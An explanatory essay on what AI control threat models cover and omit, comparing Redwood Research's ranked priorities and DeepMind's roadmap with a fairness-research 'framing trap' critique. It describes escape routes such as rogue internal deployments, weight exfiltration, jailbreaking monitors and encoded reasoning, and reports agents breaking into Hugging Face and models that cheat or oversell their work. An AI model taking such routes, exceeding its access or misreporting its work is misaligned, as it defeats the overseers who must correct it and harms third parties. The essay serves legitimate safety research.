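# Harms that AI control threat models leave out

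## What AI control guards against, and what it leaves out

AI control is the part of AI safety concerned with safeguards that prevent unacceptable outcomes even if an AI model is misaligned (has aims its developer would reject) and tries to defeat them. Typical safeguards are a weaker, trusted model that checks a stronger model's actions, limits on what the stronger model can access, and human review of suspicious actions. Redwood Research, an AI safety and security nonprofit, introduced the approach in a paper that its *Reading List* dates to December 2023. Large developers have since adopted it. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind plans to apply it to the AI agents (models that can run code and use other tools) it uses internally.

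Alignment, the more familiar approach to safety, tries to give a model the right aims to begin with. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, which first made the general case for control, treats alignment and control as separate lines of defence against scheming. Scheming here means a model's deliberate, concealed pursuit of aims its developer would reject; the essay uses the word more narrowly, for a model that picks its actions to maximise its chance of eventually seizing power. Alignment work tries to ensure that the model is not scheming, while control work tries to ensure that a scheming model would fail. The essay compares control to corporate security, in which a careful company arranges its systems so that a few compromised employees cannot do it grave damage, rather than relying entirely on each employee's honesty.

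A developer tests its safeguards with a control evaluation. It first decides which of its models are capable enough that it cannot rule out scheming, and treats those as untrusted. A red team, whose members play the attacker, then searches for strategies an untrusted model could use to bring about an unacceptable outcome, trains the model to carry them out, and estimates how likely they are to succeed. Catching the model in the act counts as a success for the safeguards. The evaluation measures what the model could do, not what it is inclined to do, and this is the main reason the essay gives for why control is easier to assess than alignment. But somebody has to decide beforehand which outcomes are unacceptable. The essay's two examples are a model that copies its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company and a model that hacks the company's data centre.

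### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model states who might cause harm, how, to what or whom, and which outcomes count. AI control borrowed the practice from computer security. *Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities* (Gomez, 2025) recommends that a control project first identify the hazards, then assess the harm each could do, set a tolerance for risk, and build scenarios in which hazards combine into an outcome beyond that tolerance. The analyst looks for gaps in the existing safeguards only after these steps, so a harm dropped early never reaches the stage where someone designs a safeguard against it.

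Control research usually treats the model as the adversary. In DeepMind's roadmap, Phuong and colleagues assume that every running copy of an untrusted model has the same hostile goal and does its best to coordinate with the others and evade oversight, and that all human employees are trusted. They do not expect real models to be so hostile or so well organised, but they make the assumption to keep the defences conservative.

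Which outcomes count as failures of control is much less settled, even across Redwood's own pages. Redwood Research's *AI Control*, a short summary for newcomers, calls an AI controlled if it cannot "cause damage" even when egregiously misaligned. The founding essay refers instead to "unacceptably bad outcomes". Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* narrows this to "existential problems", roughly threats to humanity's survival or its control over its own future. Filan (2024), in *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview with two of the field's founders, introduces control as ensuring that AI systems could not take over the world even if they tried. A misaligned model that wiped a hospital's appointment records would fail the first of these tests but pass the last.

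Threat models with the same adversary can consider different victims. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) also treats the model as an untrustworthy insider, but it starts from the United States government's definition of insider risk, so the harms it counts are those to national security, government operations and sensitive information. It treats a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, which Redwood Research counts as a step towards catastrophe, as possible theft of government or contractor property. Redwood's description of its mission, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, has a wider set of victims that includes developers "and human institutions broadly".

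### Rogue deployments and stolen weights

Control research focuses on the developer's data centre because of an argument about which steps towards a catastrophe are easy and which are hard. Redwood Research's June 2024 essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines a rogue deployment as a running copy of a model without the usual safeguards. The deployment is internal if it runs in the developer's data centre and external if it runs elsewhere, typically after weight exfiltration, in which the model or people take the model's parameters from the developer's servers.

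The essay argues that causing a catastrophe takes a lot of work. Amassing wealth, weapons or mass influence on a globally significant scale is hard for humans, and a model that is not wildly more capable than humans would need many actions to do it. Safeguards give defenders a chance to catch the model at each one. But starting a rogue deployment might take only twenty lines of simple code if the model already has access to its own weights, and nobody monitors what the deployment does once it is running. Even a small one, such as the essay's example of ten processors for an hour, would let the model take thousands of unmonitored steps towards a larger and longer-lasting one. A scheming model's best plan is therefore quite likely to start a rogue deployment first and then use it to cause a catastrophe, and the defender's best opportunity to stop it comes in the first stage.

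The essay uses "catastrophe" for the end result, such as a war or a seizure of power, and calls a rogue deployment an "instrumental catastrophe", an event after which the end result becomes likely and hard to stop. This explains why much of the field's effort goes into preventing things that hurt no one directly, such as a process that runs without a log, because of what might follow from them.

According to the 2024 essay, scheming models, people inside the company and hackers outside it could all start a rogue deployment. An employee might run the model unmonitored for personal gain, senior managers might use it in a power struggle, or somebody might skip the safety steps out of laziness. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) identifies autonomous models and human insiders as the two main sources of threat from a developer's internal use of AI. It distinguishes sabotage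 and internal misuse, which do harm from within the company, from exfiltration, which takes the model out of it. Phuong and colleagues leave out human attackers, as does Redwood's ranking of threats.

### Redwood's three clusters and seven priorities

That ranking is the fullest published statement of control's aims and their order of priority. Ryan Greenblatt wrote it, and Redwood's reading list dates it to March 2025. It covers only threats that arise from misalignment and could plausibly raise existential risk, and it sorts them into three clusters.

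One cluster is violations of the developer's internal security rules, such as the rule that a monitor must always watch the agents working inside the company. This cluster includes rogue deployments, undeclared training runs and tricks that reliably blind the monitor. Another is sabotage of work that bears on AI risk. A model asked to do safety research, harden the company's security or train its successor could deliberately do the job badly or plant a hidden flaw. The third is side effects, which are harms the model causes other than through the work it hands over. It might persuade employees to disregard safety concerns, hack outside organisations, or make money and use it to fund harmful projects. The clusters overlap, as Redwood Research acknowledges. Theft of a company's research secrets could fall under any of them.

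From these the essay derives seven priorities, most important first:

1. Prevent or catch rogue internal deployments.
2. Get useful, unsabotaged work out of possibly misaligned models, starting with safety research that people can easily check, then other checkable software work, then tasks such as biodefence.
3. Prevent or catch other security failures, weight exfiltration among them.
4. Prevent substantial manipulation and persuasion.
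5. Reduce the risk that models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on tests of their capabilities.
6. Get useful, unsabotaged work on tasks that are hard to check, such as conceptual research and strategic advice.
7. Prevent very egregious, large-scale side effects, including terrorism and the hacking of outside parties, where no rogue deployment is involved.

Internal rogue deployments rank first because of the computing power they could use. A model that secretly used, say, a quarter of the company's machines, and could tamper with whatever else ran on them, would effectively control the company's core operations. It could design weapons, plan attacks and corrupt the alignment research meant to stop it. A copy that escaped to outside servers ranks lower because it would normally have far less computing power and no privileged access, although according to the essay it could still be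 lethal if, for instance, it allied itself with a government. Sabotage ranks high because Greenblatt's plan for getting through the dangerous period relies on controlled models to help build trustworthy successors, and sabotaged safety research would make that plan fail.

The order also depends on how much a developer will sacrifice. It assumes a company able and willing to pause for about six months to deal with misalignment. If the company were less committed, getting useful work would rank above preventing rogue internal deployments, which might then be infeasible to prevent. If the company would pause for more than five years, preventing exfiltration might rank above getting useful work, because an escaped model could make the pause impossible to sustain. Neither change would give manipulation or the hacking of outsiders a higher priority.

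Greenblatt lists terrorism last, with the remark "plausibly very easy". He ranks it low because he expects ordinary monitoring to catch it, not because he considers the harm small, provided that the model is not in a rogue deployment and cannot pass hidden reasoning along in coded text. This forecast could be corrected by events such as the 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), which Redwood Research helped investigate. His low concern about manipulation is less well supported. He names diffuse influence as the side effect most likely to get past reasonable checks, but says he is not very worried about the versions that would.

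### Concentrated and diffuse failures

The ranking is based on a distinction between concentrated and diffuse failures. In a concentrated failure, a few actions by the model are enough to cause grave harm. A diffuse failure, which the 2025 essay calls "non-concentrated", takes many actions that each matter little alone. Breaches of internal security are mostly concentrated, while sabotage and side effects are mostly diffuse.

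The two call for different safeguards. If a few actions can do great damage, the developer has to hold back suspicious ones until somebody has reviewed them, and the review must be quick or it will stall important projects. If damage builds up slowly, the model can keep working while reviewers check a sample of its output later. Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. Sabotaging a single critical piece of work once could have grave results, though Redwood Research expects such cases to be rare and easy to identify. A comment on the essay adds that harm caused by very few actions isn't always fast. One batch of poisoned training data might misalign the next model, but the company has plenty of time to find the problem before it trains on the data.

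Diffuse failures are slower and also harder to prove. In research sabotage, according to Redwood's reading list, each failure is only weak evidence of malign intent, even when investigated. Phuong and colleagues describe a version specific to AI, in which many copies of one model each carry out a harmless-looking step of a single attack. They also suggest that spreading failures over time could make them harder for the model to pull off, because it takes more coordination, but also harder for the company to detect, because the actions are scattered.

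A diffuse failure is easily confused with diffuse harm, which is harm spread thinly over many people, however many actions cause it and whether or not anyone intends it. Redwood's 2024 essay describes a hypothetical model, widely used as a companion, that slowly shifts public opinion until a catastrophe follows. That is a diffuse failure, and it falls within the threat model because the model is scheming and the result is catastrophic. If the same companion made a million users slightly lonelier, and neither the model nor any person intended it, the harm would be diffuse but there would be no control failure. A single hostile act that published a million people's private messages would be a concentrated failure, even though its harm would be spread widely.

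### What the threat model covers, ranks low or omits

The table compares nine harms with Redwood's March 2025 ranking. The ranking is one researcher's, and other work in the field differs on some points about which harms AI control covers.

| Harm | Who starts it | Where it happens | Who bears it | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored copy of the model in the data centre | Scheming model | Inside the developer | The developer, then potentially everyone | Covered, first |
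| Sabotaged safety research | Scheming model | Inside the developer | Everyone who depends on later models being safe | Covered, second |
| Weight exfiltration by the model | Scheming model | From the developer's servers to outside ones | The developer, then potentially everyone | Covered, third |
| Manipulation of staff or the public | Scheming model | Wherever people talk to the model | The people influenced, then potentially everyone | Covered, fourth; judged less pressing |
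| Hacking of an outside organisation without a rogue deployment | Scheming model | A third party's systems | The third party | Ranked low, last of seven |
| Unmonitored use of the model by an employee | Employee | Inside the developer | Rivals, the public or the company | Absent here; included in Redwood's 2024 essay |
| Fraud or a cyberattack with the model's help | Customer | Outside the developer | Third parties | Absent |
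| Bad advice or deleted files through honest error | No one, by intent | A user's conversation or computer | The user | Absent |
| Gradual loss of work, skills or trust | Many companies and users together | Society at large | Many people, each a little | Absent |

Redwood's side-effects cluster includes models that "run amok" in external deployment (use by people outside the company), so long as this adds to the risk of AI takeover. But the ranking includes no goal of protecting users for their own sake, stopping customers from misusing a model that works as designed, or limiting social effects that don't require a scheming model. The threat model excludes these harms for different reasons. In customer misuse, the adversary is the customer rather than the model. Honest errors involve no adversary and are usually too small to count. A gradual loss of skills or trust has no single route that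 a monitor could watch.

Redwood works on some of these problems under other headings. Its reading list includes a post by Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris on catastrophic misuse, and one by Josh Clymer on extending control evaluations to threats other than scheming. Redwood Research's *An overview of control measures* notes that some of the same safeguards would help guard against humans seizing power. The omission of these harms from the threat model therefore does not show that Redwood thinks they are unimportant.

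DeepMind's threat model, by Phuong and colleagues, includes a category called direct harm, defined as immediate damage "to the company or the public", which sounds broader than anything in Redwood's list. But two of its three central examples, the permanent destruction of a critical asset and the leak of secrets such as model weights, are losses to the company first. The third is severe external harm, in which agents conduct or support crimes such as cyberattacks. Phuong and colleagues note in a footnote that much of this risk may come from external deployments or from threats driven by humans, both of which are out of scope. They also leave severe external harm out when they match each threat with the techniques an attacker might use, because it is "very broad". As a result, the threat model covers harm to the public in much less detail than harm to the company.

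### Where the safeguard stands and whose harm counts

Calling all this developer-centred confuses where a safeguard operates with whom it is meant to protect. Redwood's safeguards operate mostly inside the developer, around the agents that do its research, but they are meant to prevent harm that would fall on everybody. The ranking is narrow about the severity and cause of harm but not about the victims, since an existential catastrophe would harm everyone.

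Moving a safeguard from the model's developer to its deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, does not by itself widen the set of people it protects. Suppose a hospital buys access to a model and runs its own monitor over it. If the monitor looks only for attacks on the hospital's network, the safety claim still does not cover a patient who receives a wrong dose because of the model's error.

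A safeguard can also catch problems that its threat model doesn't describe. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reported that DeepMind had analysed about a million coding tasks done by its agents, and that most of the events its monitors flagged happened because an agent misread a request or was too eager to complete it, without adversarial intent. DeepMind says the work helped it build a live monitor that can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion. The figures are DeepMind's own, and they don't cover events the monitors missed. Still, the system was built with a hostile model in mind, and it mostly found mistakes of a kind that Redwood's ranking does not mention.

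A critic of the boundary might therefore want safeguards in more places, or want existing safeguards to cover more kinds of harm. An argument for one of these changes doesn't necessarily support the other. Fairness researchers use the term "framing trap" for the failure to model the whole system over which a social criterion is meant to hold. Defenders of control can reply that a field set up to prevent one kind of disaster has no duty to address every other kind. The question is whether limiting the threat model to scheming models and existential outcomes is a fault or only a choice of scope.

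## The case for drawing the line around the developer

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, whose essays for Redwood Research set out much of control's threat model, treat the boundary as a matter of priorities. Neither seems to have written a defence of the boundary itself, so this section draws on essays they wrote for other purposes and on a paper in which Google DeepMind explains its own choice of scope. The reasons concern how severe a harm could be, how much harm a single safeguard could prevent, and whether a developer could build and test that safeguard.

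### Few actions to escape, many to cause a catastrophe

In Redwood Research's 2024 essay on rogue deployments, Shlegeris argues that starting one takes very few actions, while causing a catastrophe takes a great many. He concludes that a developer should make a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) with two claims about what happens while the safeguards are on. The first is that the model won't directly cause a catastrophe, and the second is that no rogue deployment will start. If both claims hold, no catastrophe can happen, because every route to one either stays under the safeguards or begins with an escape from them. Shlegeris thinks safety staff should share responsibility for rogue deployments, which many people regard as a problem for security staff.

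The premise about many actions applies to models that are "not wildly more creative and intelligent than humans", as Shlegeris expects the first models with transformative effects to be. A far more capable model might need only a few actions, or might take actions that no reviewer would recognise as dangerous. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, regards such superhuman strategies as the central challenge in restricting what a rogue AI could do. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that AI research done by AI could soon lead to billions of agents that outdo the best humans at almost everything. If he is right, the premise may hold for only a short time.

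Human-level models might also find shortcuts. The most compelling one Shlegeris has heard of is poisoning a successor's training data. A table in Redwood Research's essay adds another, in which a model sends an unsuspecting biologist DNA sequences that turn out to cause a pandemic. In both cases a person or another model does the rest of the work, so counting only the first model's actions understates the danger.

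A model that takes many actions gives its developer many chances to catch it, but only if somebody is watching and can intervene. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*. Some of them went on to break into Hugging Face. Peter Salib, co-director of a centre on AI law and risk, said on a Lawfare podcast that OpenAI did not know about any of this until Hugging Face told it. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* examined this and several similar incidents and found that all of them took at least several days to detect, and some took weeks or months.

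This is a stronger objection to OpenAI's practice than to Shlegeris's argument. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were operating under reduced safeguards, so the incident did not test the full safeguards. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay that disputes some of the AI safety community's reading of these events, says that known control methods would have prevented the break-in. But a safety case that relies on many chances to catch the model needs evidence that the company uses them. Shlegeris himself mentions a related weakness, which is that a company that promises its customers strict privacy might be unable to stop an attacker from refining a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety training) over many attempts.

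### Slow persuasion and planted errors

Some catastrophes could happen with every safeguard still on. Redwood Research's 2024 essay lists a jailbreak that makes the monitor approve everything, and large-scale reasoning in a code that the monitor can't detect. It also describes "extremely subtle long-term failure", in which no single output looks wrong. The companion model that slowly shifts public opinion is one example. Another is a model that plants carefully chosen errors in the intelligence analyses it writes for the CIA, leading the agency to recommend a foolish war. Reviewers who sample the outputs could miss the bias because it is so slight in each one.

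These exceptions make it awkward to draw the line around the developer, because the damage happens elsewhere. Finding a pattern in the intelligence analyses would require comparing many of them with what turned out to be true, which the agency is much better placed to do than the company that built the model. The companion's developer could read every conversation and still not know whether its users' politics had changed more than other people's.

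Greenblatt has low concern about manipulation, but he assumes basic checks and training, and he says it "could be more concerning" with no checks at all. His view therefore depends on somebody checking the conversations where manipulation would happen. Many of those conversations are in products other companies run.

### Computing power and access inside the data centre

Greenblatt ranks internal rogue copies above stolen ones because of the developer's computing power and the access internal copies would have. His forecasts about AI research make both advantages even more valuable. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he said he would expect something like four or five years of progress in one year once AIs match the top human experts at AI research. A rogue copy with access to that process would have a great advantage over one that had to rent servers.

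Shlegeris adds in Redwood Research's 2024 essay that a company might catch weight exfiltration by limiting how much data can leave the data centre, but that this would do nothing about an internal copy, which never has to leave. However, the company knows where an internal copy is running and can shut down the whole data centre, at great expense, if it has to.

All this assumes that models have direct access to their own weights and plenty of computing power, and that nobody notices when some of that computing power goes missing. Greenblatt thinks large-scale theft of computing power is most plausible once AIs do most of the company's research and the staff have lost track of what is running. Even then, he calls the viability of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear" and asks security experts to study it. Shlegeris says whether these deployments are a problem at all depends on the interface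 the models have to work through. A developer that could get useful research from models without giving them access to their weights would remove much of the threat.

The comparison between internal and external copies would also matter less if many other people already had the weights. Redwood Research notes in its ranking that one more escaped copy adds less danger when the model is openly available or several groups have stolen it. But then safeguards inside the developer would also protect the public less, because anyone with a copy could run it without them. In any case, the comparison is a reason to rank one security failure above another, but not a reason to leave out harm to users.

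### Sabotaged safety research

Greenblatt's plan ends with the developer handing the work over to a trusted successor that controlled models have helped to build. He therefore worries most about sabotage that would leave the successor misaligned or poorly guarded, and less about sabotage that helps a takeover directly, for example by undermining biodefence or the safeguards on autonomous weapons. If a company trusts a successor it shouldn't, every defence the successor then builds is suspect, including defences against harms unrelated to scheming.

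This is probably the best reason for giving special attention to what happens inside the company. It assumes that developers will hand much of their safety research to AI, that they will act on the results, and that people cannot easily check the work. If any of these assumptions is false, sabotage does less damage. The argument also treats deliberate sabotage as the main way the research would go wrong, but Greenblatt's more recent work suggests another.

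Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes one researcher's impressions of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long and difficult tasks, the models often oversold their work, skipped the harder parts or cheated without making that clear. He does not think this reflects coherent hostile goals or intentional sabotage, but he argues that it harms safety research more than research on making models more capable, because more of the safety work is hard to check. He thinks the difference is modest so far. He also says that his use of the models is unusual and probably makes the problems more common.

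If he is right, safety research deserves the priority he gives it, but a model can spoil that research with bad work even if it isn't scheming. Safeguards against sabotage would catch some of this work but might not catch all of it, since Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when nobody had told them what kind to look for.

### A bounded system and a named outcome

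A control claim has the form "whatever the model tries, this will not happen". To test it, a red team has to know which systems the model can reach and what counts as a win. Breaches of internal security suit this kind of test. For instance, a single unmonitored agent would break the rule that every agent is monitored. The claim "the model does not make its users lonelier" is much harder to test, because no single event would show that the claim was false.

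In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They note that the model in a control evaluation attempts only a stand-in for the harm. The evaluation's result can support a claim that the company would notice a harmful output and act in time to prevent the harm.

Such a test is informative only if the stand-in resembles the real harm and the system has the limits the testers think it has. In some of the incidents Transformer describes, an outside evaluator had given models internet access by mistake. Any safety claim that assumed they had no access would have been invalid.

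The argument shows that a safety claim needs a line around something, but not that the line belongs around the developer. A hospital could name the outcome "no patient receives a dose that the prescriber did not approve" and test its own system against a hostile model. Greenblatt's ranking also includes manipulation, even though manipulation has no clear moment of failure. The need for testable claims helps explain why control research began with security breaches, but it doesn't rule out bounded claims about other places and victims.

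### DeepMind's four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues give the clearest statement of the view that other harms can wait. They limit their paper to severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". For many other risks they recommend a strategy they call "observe and mitigate", in which a company releases a technology in stages, watches for problems, and then adds safety measures for those that occur. They warn that premature precautions often backfire. But a severe harm would do too much damage for anyone to wait until it occurs. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to use theoretical analysis to rule out the possibility that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere.

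They then sort risks into four areas by features such as who, if anyone, has bad intent, because those features affect which safeguards will help.

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give answers that it knows to be wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny.
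- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it.

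The areas can overlap, as when a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help steal its weights, and Shah and colleagues don't claim that the areas cover everything. Their paper deals with both misuse and misalignment, so its scope is already wider than that of Redwood's ranking. It presents control as a second line of defence in case alignment fails.

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes and structural risks for different reasons. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely, since mistakes involve no adversary. They concede that such methods have a good record with human mistakes partly because the bar for severe harm is so high. They exclude structural risks because these often need their own solutions, including new norms and institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to provide.

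The case for leaving out mistakes therefore depends on how likely they are to be severe, while the case for leaving out structural risks depends on what a developer can do. A structural harm could be severe and permanent and still be out of scope. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, and Shah and colleagues say governance is "equally if not more important" than the technical measures they cover. But the division gives no reason to think the excluded harms are small or correctable later.

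"Observe and mitigate" also depends on somebody noticing the harm, tracing it to the AI, and having the authority to fix it while that is still possible. A deleted file usually meets these conditions, but a gradual loss of skills may not, since people could depend on the system by the time anyone measures the loss. The definition of severity is another problem. Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold to society, but they say that a harm that happens regularly, such as a self-driving car crash, does not count as severe. Under that rule, a small daily harm to millions of people could never count as severe, however large the total.

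A narrow focus on misalignment could worsen misuse, another risk that DeepMind keeps in scope. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. This is a stronger argument against relying on alignment than against control, because the paper includes control methods, along with robustness and good governance, among the measures that seem essential for reducing the risk of misuse.

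### The ranking since July 2026

Neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt appears to have published a revised ranking since the Hugging Face break-in, although Greenblatt has seen the evidence firsthand. He and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it, according to Pacifici's (2026) notice of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Redwood Research's podcast episode *The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident* covers questions such as why control measures had not caught the agents and what the incident does and doesn't show about misalignment. In an undated note on his 2024 essay, Shlegeris wrote that rogue internal deployments were still probably more important to think about than self-exfiltration when a company uses possibly misaligned agents internally.

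The incident gives some support to that order. OpenAI says its models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that starts with taking over the AI company, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). Greenblatt's top priority is supposed to block that route.

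The ranking looks weaker at the bottom, where it puts harm to third parties last on the grounds that hacks of outside organisations are easy to catch. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, counts breaking into other systems and breaking out of containment among the things AIs have already done, while full escape and infiltrating a company from within remain hypothetical. Greenblatt's forecast assumed that somebody monitors the AIs "reasonably at all", and OpenAI's failure to notice the break-in suggests that the company did not meet that condition in these evaluations. The forecast may still be right about what monitoring can do, but it is a poor reason to put harm to third parties last if developers don't reliably monitor their models.

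## The case that the line is a framing trap

The case for drawing the line around the developer depends on the assumption that a company can learn a lot about safety by studying its own systems. Researchers in fair machine learning once made a similar assumption about algorithms, and in 2019 five scholars with a stake in that field argued that it was wrong.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness is a property of whole social systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that a machine-learning model is only one component of them. Other researchers in their field had relied on abstraction, the practice of describing a system only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. They treated the model as such a system and tried to make it fair by adjusting its data or its predictions. Selbst, boyd and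 colleagues criticize this general method, though they consider most individual papers in the field excellent on their own terms.

### Three frames and a bail hearing

Selbst and colleagues define the framing trap as a failure to model the whole system in which a social criterion, such as fairness, is supposed to hold. They distinguish three frames, each wider than the last. In the algorithmic frame, a designer chooses how to represent the data and which outcomes to predict, then checks how accurately the model predicts them. Fairness can't be defined in this frame, because the frame covers only how well the predictions match the labels. The data frame adds the inputs and outputs, so a researcher can ask whether the training data are biased and require the model to satisfy a formal measure of fairness. Much research on fair machine learning uses this frame. The sociotechnical frame adds the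 people and institutions that act on the model's output.

The main example is a tool that helps judges decide what to do with defendants before trial. Its output is usually a prediction of whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. But the court decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention, and the system's fairness depends on those decisions. Judges don't follow the tool consistently. Some may defer to it too readily, while others depart from it in biased ways or ignore it.

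Suppose the tool assesses 1,000 defendants from each of two groups and recommends detaining 300 (30%) in each. Its designers can truthfully guarantee that it treats the groups alike. The judges detain everyone the tool recommends detaining, but they also detain 35 of the 700 people it recommends releasing in the first group (5%) and 105 of the 700 in the second (15%). The detention rates are then 33.5% and 40.5%, so the groups are treated unequally even though the tool does what its designers promised.

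More generally, suppose the tool recommends detention for a share *r* of each group, and judges also detain shares *a* and *b* of the remaining defendants in the two groups. The gap is then (1 − *r*)(*b* − *a*), which here is 0.7 × 0.1, or seven percentage points. The designers can set only *r*, so with *r* at 30%, the gap could be anything from zero to 70 points, depending on the judges. An audit of the tool alone would find no disparity in any of these cases.

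The other four traps are moving a tool into a social setting its designers did not have in mind (portability), treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a contested idea (formalism), overlooking how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it (the ripple effect), and assuming that the best solution must be technical (solutionism). The ripple effect also matters for monitoring.

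Selbst and colleagues recommend that designers draw a boundary around "at least one technical element and one social element", such as an institution, a regulation or a possible human action. They don't ask designers to model everything, which they say would eliminate the benefits of abstraction. They also want designers to make clear which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers.

### Applying the argument to control

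Selbst and colleagues wrote more than four years before Redwood Research introduced AI control, but their reasoning can be applied to it in five steps:

1. People want AI to be safe, and safety, like fairness, depends on what happens to people.
2. A control evaluation covers a smaller system, made up of the model, its monitors, the staff who review suspicious actions and the developer's computers.
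3. The evaluation produces a result about that smaller system, for example that a red team could not start a rogue deployment.
4. What happens to a patient, a customer or a voter also depends on what hospitals, businesses and public agencies do with the model's output. The evaluation has no model of them, just as the bail tool's guarantee has no model of the judge.
5. The result therefore cannot show that the AI is safe.

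Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a closely related argument about alignment and cites Selbst and colleagues in support. He says researchers typically treat alignment as a property of a single AI system, but a group of aligned systems may behave badly together, and a well-behaved group may still do harm once it interacts with people and institutions. In one experiment he cites, teams of agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although their developer had trained the underlying models to follow ethical principles. He acknowledges that no such study has shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned. The experiment is therefore evidence that safety training doesn't guarantee good group behaviour, but it provides little evidence about what perfectly aligned agents would do.

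The point about groups of models is a weaker objection to control, because DeepMind's roadmap already assumes that hostile copies work together and so covers bad behaviour by a group. The point about institutions is harder to answer. Großmann gives the example of AI making it so easy to submit public comments, applications and legal filings that they overwhelm offices built to handle what humans can write. Each submission may be legitimate and every model may be doing as its user asked, so a monitor that looks for hostile actions would have nothing to flag.

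### Which claims a developer can check

The comparison with fairness fails in one important respect, because a developer can define "no weights left the servers" entirely inside its own frame, while nobody can define fairness inside the algorithmic frame. Whether the developer's claim is true depends on the servers, the network and the people with access to them. A judge can undo the bail tool's equality, but nothing a customer does with the model's answers can make the claim about the weights false.

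An evaluation that assumes all employees are trustworthy, as DeepMind's roadmap does, can show that the model could not remove the weights, but not that nobody else did.

A claim about catastrophe requires assumptions about the world outside the company. Shlegeris's safety case, for example, relies on the assumption that a catastrophe would take many actions by the model, which may not hold if someone outside the company does most of the work. The unsuspecting biologist who starts a pandemic plays much the same role as the judge in the bail example, since both outcomes depend on what a person does with the model's output.

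Großmann considers the objection that alignment is meant to prevent only catastrophes. He replies that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, but small changes in a complex society can cross thresholds that are hard to foresee. If he is right, then without a good model of society, nobody can claim to have prevented every AI catastrophe. Blocking a known route to catastrophe may still be worthwhile, though, and Großmann doesn't estimate how much danger comes from other routes.

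The table applies the comparison to four claims a developer might make after a successful control evaluation.

| Claim | What determines whether it is true | Is all of that inside the developer's boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| The model could not copy its weights off the servers | The model's abilities, the company's security, its monitors and reviewers | Yes |
| Nobody copied the weights off the servers | All of the above, plus employees and hackers | Only if the evaluation covers human attackers too |
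| The model cannot cause a catastrophe | All of the above, plus what people outside do with the model's output | Only in part; the rest depends on assumptions about the world |
| The model is safe for a hospital's patients | The model's errors, the hospital's staff and procedures, and the patients themselves | No |

This suggests a way to tell a stated scope from a framing trap. Evaluators have fallen into the trap if their claim, as an outsider would read it, depends on something they neither modelled nor stated as an assumption. For example, a developer that reports "our red team could not get the weights out" has stated a scope, but one that reports the same result as "our AI is safe" has fallen into the trap, however good the evaluation was.

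By this test, the field's main documents mostly state a scope. Greenblatt acknowledges the limits of his ranking, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their paper. Redwood's short summary for newcomers is easier to criticize because it says that a controlled AI cannot "cause damage", and tests for escape and sabotage would not support a claim that broad.

Such loose wording can have lasting effects. Selbst and colleagues borrow an idea from the sociology of technology called closure by redefinition, in which people redefine a problem so that the solution they already have counts as solving it. They worry that designers will come to regard a system as fair simply because it contains a mathematical definition of fairness. The same could happen with control if companies in their announcements, or regulators in their rules, began using "controlled" to mean "safe".

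### Reviewers are inside the frame, but the public is outside

Control research already includes some people in its systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical developer's safeguards, based on public documents and recent control research. There, staff examine a minority of cases in depth, review agent-written code before adding it to the company's software, and approve commands that are not on a permitted list. Each of these is a "possibility of human action", one of the social elements that Selbst and colleagues suggest including, so control meets their minimum.

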